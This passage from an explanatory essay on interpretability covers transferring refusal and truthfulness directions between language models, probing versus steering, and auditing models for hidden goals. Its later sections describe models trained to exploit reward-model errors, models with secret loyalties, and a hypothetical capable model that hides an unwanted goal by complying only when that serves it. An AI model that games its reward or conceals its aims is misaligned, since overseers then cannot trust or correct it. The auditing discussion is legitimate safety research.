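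The choice of texts matters because regression learns nothing about directions in which its data do not vary. School mathematics contains no harmful requests, so a map fitted on it has no information about where they lie. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score *c*, from 0 to 1. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle *θ* between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

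*sin θ ≤ κ·√(1 − c²)*

where *κ* is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With *c* = 0.95 and *κ* = 1, the angle is at most 18 degrees, but with *κ* = 3 it could be about 70. In practice, maps with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the refusal effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

The 102 percent result is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems. If a map sends a representation *h* to *Ah + b*, it sends the difference between two averages, *h₁ − h₂*, to *A(h₁ − h₂)*, because *b* cancels. Any map that correctly reproduces how the target represents harmful and harmless requests must therefore reproduce the target's refusal direction, however different the models are elsewhere. The 54 percent result is stronger evidence, because ordinary questions contain little information about harmful requests.

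Carrying a direction over also saves only a modest amount of labelling. The researchers could build a refusal direction in the target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it worked about as well as the carried one. For science questions, the carried correctness direction matched one built from about 25 labelled examples. That could still be useful for features that take a lot of work to label.

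Researchers have transferred more elaborate tools between models in the same family. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved sparse autoencoders from smaller models to larger ones. The transferred autoencoders were much worse than ones trained on the larger model. Those moved from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion left between 21 and 42 percent of the variation unexplained. However, using transferred autoencoders as a starting point for further training saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation in one pair of models. The models in each pair were trained on the same data, so these results provide little evidence about transfer between different companies'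 models.

### Reading a feature and changing it

A direction that detects a feature well may be a poor one for steering. The number of open umbrellas is a good indicator of rain, but opening more umbrellas will not make it rain. Similarly, a probe can rely on activity that usually accompanies a feature but does not affect what the model does.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested directions ranging from the best probe to the difference of averages, and adjusted the strength of each so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of averages did.

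They then carried both kinds of direction between models with maps fitted on neutral text. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, which is 0.5 by chance. If the target model's own probe scored 0.95 and the carried one 0.88, the carried probe would keep 0.38/0.45, or 84 percent, of the above-chance performance. Carried probes actually kept 81 to 91 percent, while carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. Steering directions lost more than probes in 11 of 12 cases.

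This pattern is suggestive, but nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. Probe scores near the maximum also leave little room to fall. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65 to 79 percent and did better than steering in nine cases.

Steering studies also need good controls. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal across 20 ordered pairs of models. Translated directions succeeded in 71.0 percent of cases, compared with 68.0 percent for the models' own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline, but the advantage of the translated directions was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which a transferred direction for misaligned behaviour changed what models did, but random directions changed it about as much.

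### Are shared neighbours enough?

The most robust evidence for convergence concerns which inputs are neighbours. Directions need more than this. Suppose two networks represent four animals as follows:

| | Small dog | Large dog | Small cat | Large cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (11, 0) |
| Network B | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |

Every animal has the same neighbours in both networks, in the same order, so the neighbour score is 1 for any *k*. In network A, adding (1, 0) turns a small dog into a large dog and a small cat into a large cat. In network B, adding (1, 0) still turns the small dog into a large dog, but it moves the small cat to (11, 0), where there is no animal. A researcher who found a "size" direction in network A would therefore be wrong to expect one in network B.

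Showing that two models share a circuit requires still more evidence, because a neighbour score at one layer doesn't measure the steps that produced the representation or the steps that use it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied the later steps. For each word, they estimated which change to a middle layer would most increase a language model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburettor", so they compared the side effects of each rotated vector with those of the second model's own vector for the same word. Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map.

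A rotation preserves distances, so this result suggests closer agreement than You and colleagues found when they compared distances between pictures and captions. But every language model has to produce words. Vectors taken directly from the readouts, without the layers in between, gave a correlation of 0.68 through a linear map, so part of the agreement reflects outputs that the models share by design.

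Murphy and Brostow also paired language models with vision networks that had learned to label photographs and had never received text. Vectors carried from one model to the other pushed it towards the right word or label in all 437 pairs, but with only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of its own vectors. About two thirds of that effect also raised related labels, as if a push towards "terrier" were mostly a push towards "dog". Vision networks trained without labels had representations similar to those of language models, but without similar effects on the output. Their vectors shared fewer neighbours with the language models' vectors (0.140) than the vectors of networks with randomised layers did (0.174).

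Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found the same gap on a small scale. He trained a translator to convert one model's representation of a question into another's, and the translated representation could be matched to the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50 percent of cases. When he inserted it into the second model while that model was generating text, the text reflected the right question in only one of three pairs of models, and in only 7 of 30 trials for that pair. Inserting a representation at a single position may be a poor way to influence some models, so the failures in the other two pairs do not prove that those models lack shared circuits.

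Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that models share information that they hardly use. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would solve a problem, then applied it to other models, where its predictions were right 66 percent of the time. Removing the information the probe relied on changed 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the probe had found little to remove. Information about whether an answer is likely to be right might also not affect which answer a model chooses. The study supports its own claim less well than it illustrates a rule in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), that researchers who can decode something from a network still have to change it and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

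Some findings may transfer well between models because of how researchers choose them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found that people could interpret the dimensions the models shared more easily than those specific to one model. If interpretability researchers mostly publish features that people can name, they will tend to publish shared ones. When those features transfer, the rest of the network will seem more similar across models than it is.

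### Several explanations for one behaviour

A single network may not have one correct description, and a researcher needs to know whether it does before asking whether two networks contain the same circuit. Suppose two hidden units respond identically, each contributing 1 when on, and the readout answers "yes" if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit alone leaves every answer unchanged, so two different circuits account for the behaviour equally well.

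A single circuit can also have two interpretations, and nothing in the circuit itself determines which is right. For example, a component might output 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the component computes "and". If 5 volts stands for "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or".

Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used small networks that compute logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation and check each against the field's usual standards. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could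 fit in more than one place.

Networks this small may have more or less ambiguity than large ones, and nobody can list all the explanations for a large model. The result still makes claims about transfer harder to judge, because two teams could describe identical circuits differently, or find an algorithm they favour in two networks that work differently. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. On that view, a circuit has carried over if interventions based on it have the expected effects in the new model. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the description is the only correct one.

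### Does capability make interpretability superfluous?

Simon's argument suggests that interpretability should become less useful as models improve. A more capable system does what its goal requires in a wider range of conditions, so its internal limits affect its behaviour less often. If a model answered medical questions as well as the best doctors, a hospital could predict its answers by asking the doctors. On this view, researchers study current models' internals because those models are still badly adapted.

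This argument is good for tasks with a known goal and familiar conditions. But Simon's method takes the goal as given, and a trained network's goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded, as with the robot that follows green signs. Greater capability can make this difference harder to discover. A capable model with an unwanted goal might do what its developers ask whenever that serves its goal, and it would make fewer of the mistakes that could reveal the difference.

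The other condition is that the system stays within its range of adaptation, but the serious failures may be rare ones outside that range. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 of them every day. A forecast based on the task would be right about 99.99 percent of conversations but would miss all the harmful ones.

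Looking inside a model does not always improve a forecast, however. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, giving each model six attempts at every question. They trained a probe on the model's representation of the question to predict whether any of the six answers would be right, and compared it with an output-only measure, the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. The probe did better for all three models when questions they declined to answer were included. But for all three, it was no better than the output measure at separating errors that the model repeated confidently from errors that varied between attempts.

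Researchers with internal access can also change a model, which they cannot do with a forecast alone. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", the share of uncertain errors that became refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. The share rose by only 2 to 5 points among confident errors, which users would find hardest to notice.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an unwanted goal in a language model. They first trained the model on documents describing systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One error described in the documents was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests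 that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

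The design cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, although the result is often taken as a success for interpretability. The documents about reward models were in the data, and a team that found them would have had most of the answer without examining the model's representations. Four teams is also a very small sample. To measure what internal access adds, researchers would need to give some teams the weights without the data and others the data without the weights.

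A larger comparison favours behavioural methods. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that direct questions did not reveal. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Part of the difference may reflect how well the agent could use each tool.

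### Testing under load

Simon's overloaded bridge suggests why behavioural tests can work so well. Auditors can overload a model too, by giving it conflicting instructions, tempting rewards or very long tasks. If a goal doesn't change what the model does even under such conditions, it arguably hardly matters. These tests also measure the harmful behaviour itself, whereas a suspicious feature may have no effect on anything.

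The comparison with the bridge also shows the limits of such tests. Engineers know that weight breaks bridges, so they can test one by increasing the load, but auditors often do not know which conditions would expose a model. If a model misbehaved only after one particular sequence of six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10²⁸ sequences to try. An overload also exposes only the weakest part, so after developers correct a model's worst fault, it may pass the same test and still have another fault that the test does not reach.

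Internal evidence can suggest what to test. If auditors use a sparse autoencoder on a cooking assistant and find an active feature for reward models, they can write prompts about reward models and see how it responds. This saves them from trying prompts at random, and the responses help check whether they interpreted the feature correctly.

Convergence would make this easier if auditors could transfer a detector for a dangerous goal from a model they had studied to a new one. The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest a difficulty, because a transferred direction works well only if the texts used to fit the map cover the conditions in which the direction operates. Auditors may not know how to produce those conditions for a rare failure. A detector transferred using ordinary text could therefore miss the failure, so auditors should treat a negative result as weak evidence until they have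 tested the detector on a model known to have the fault.
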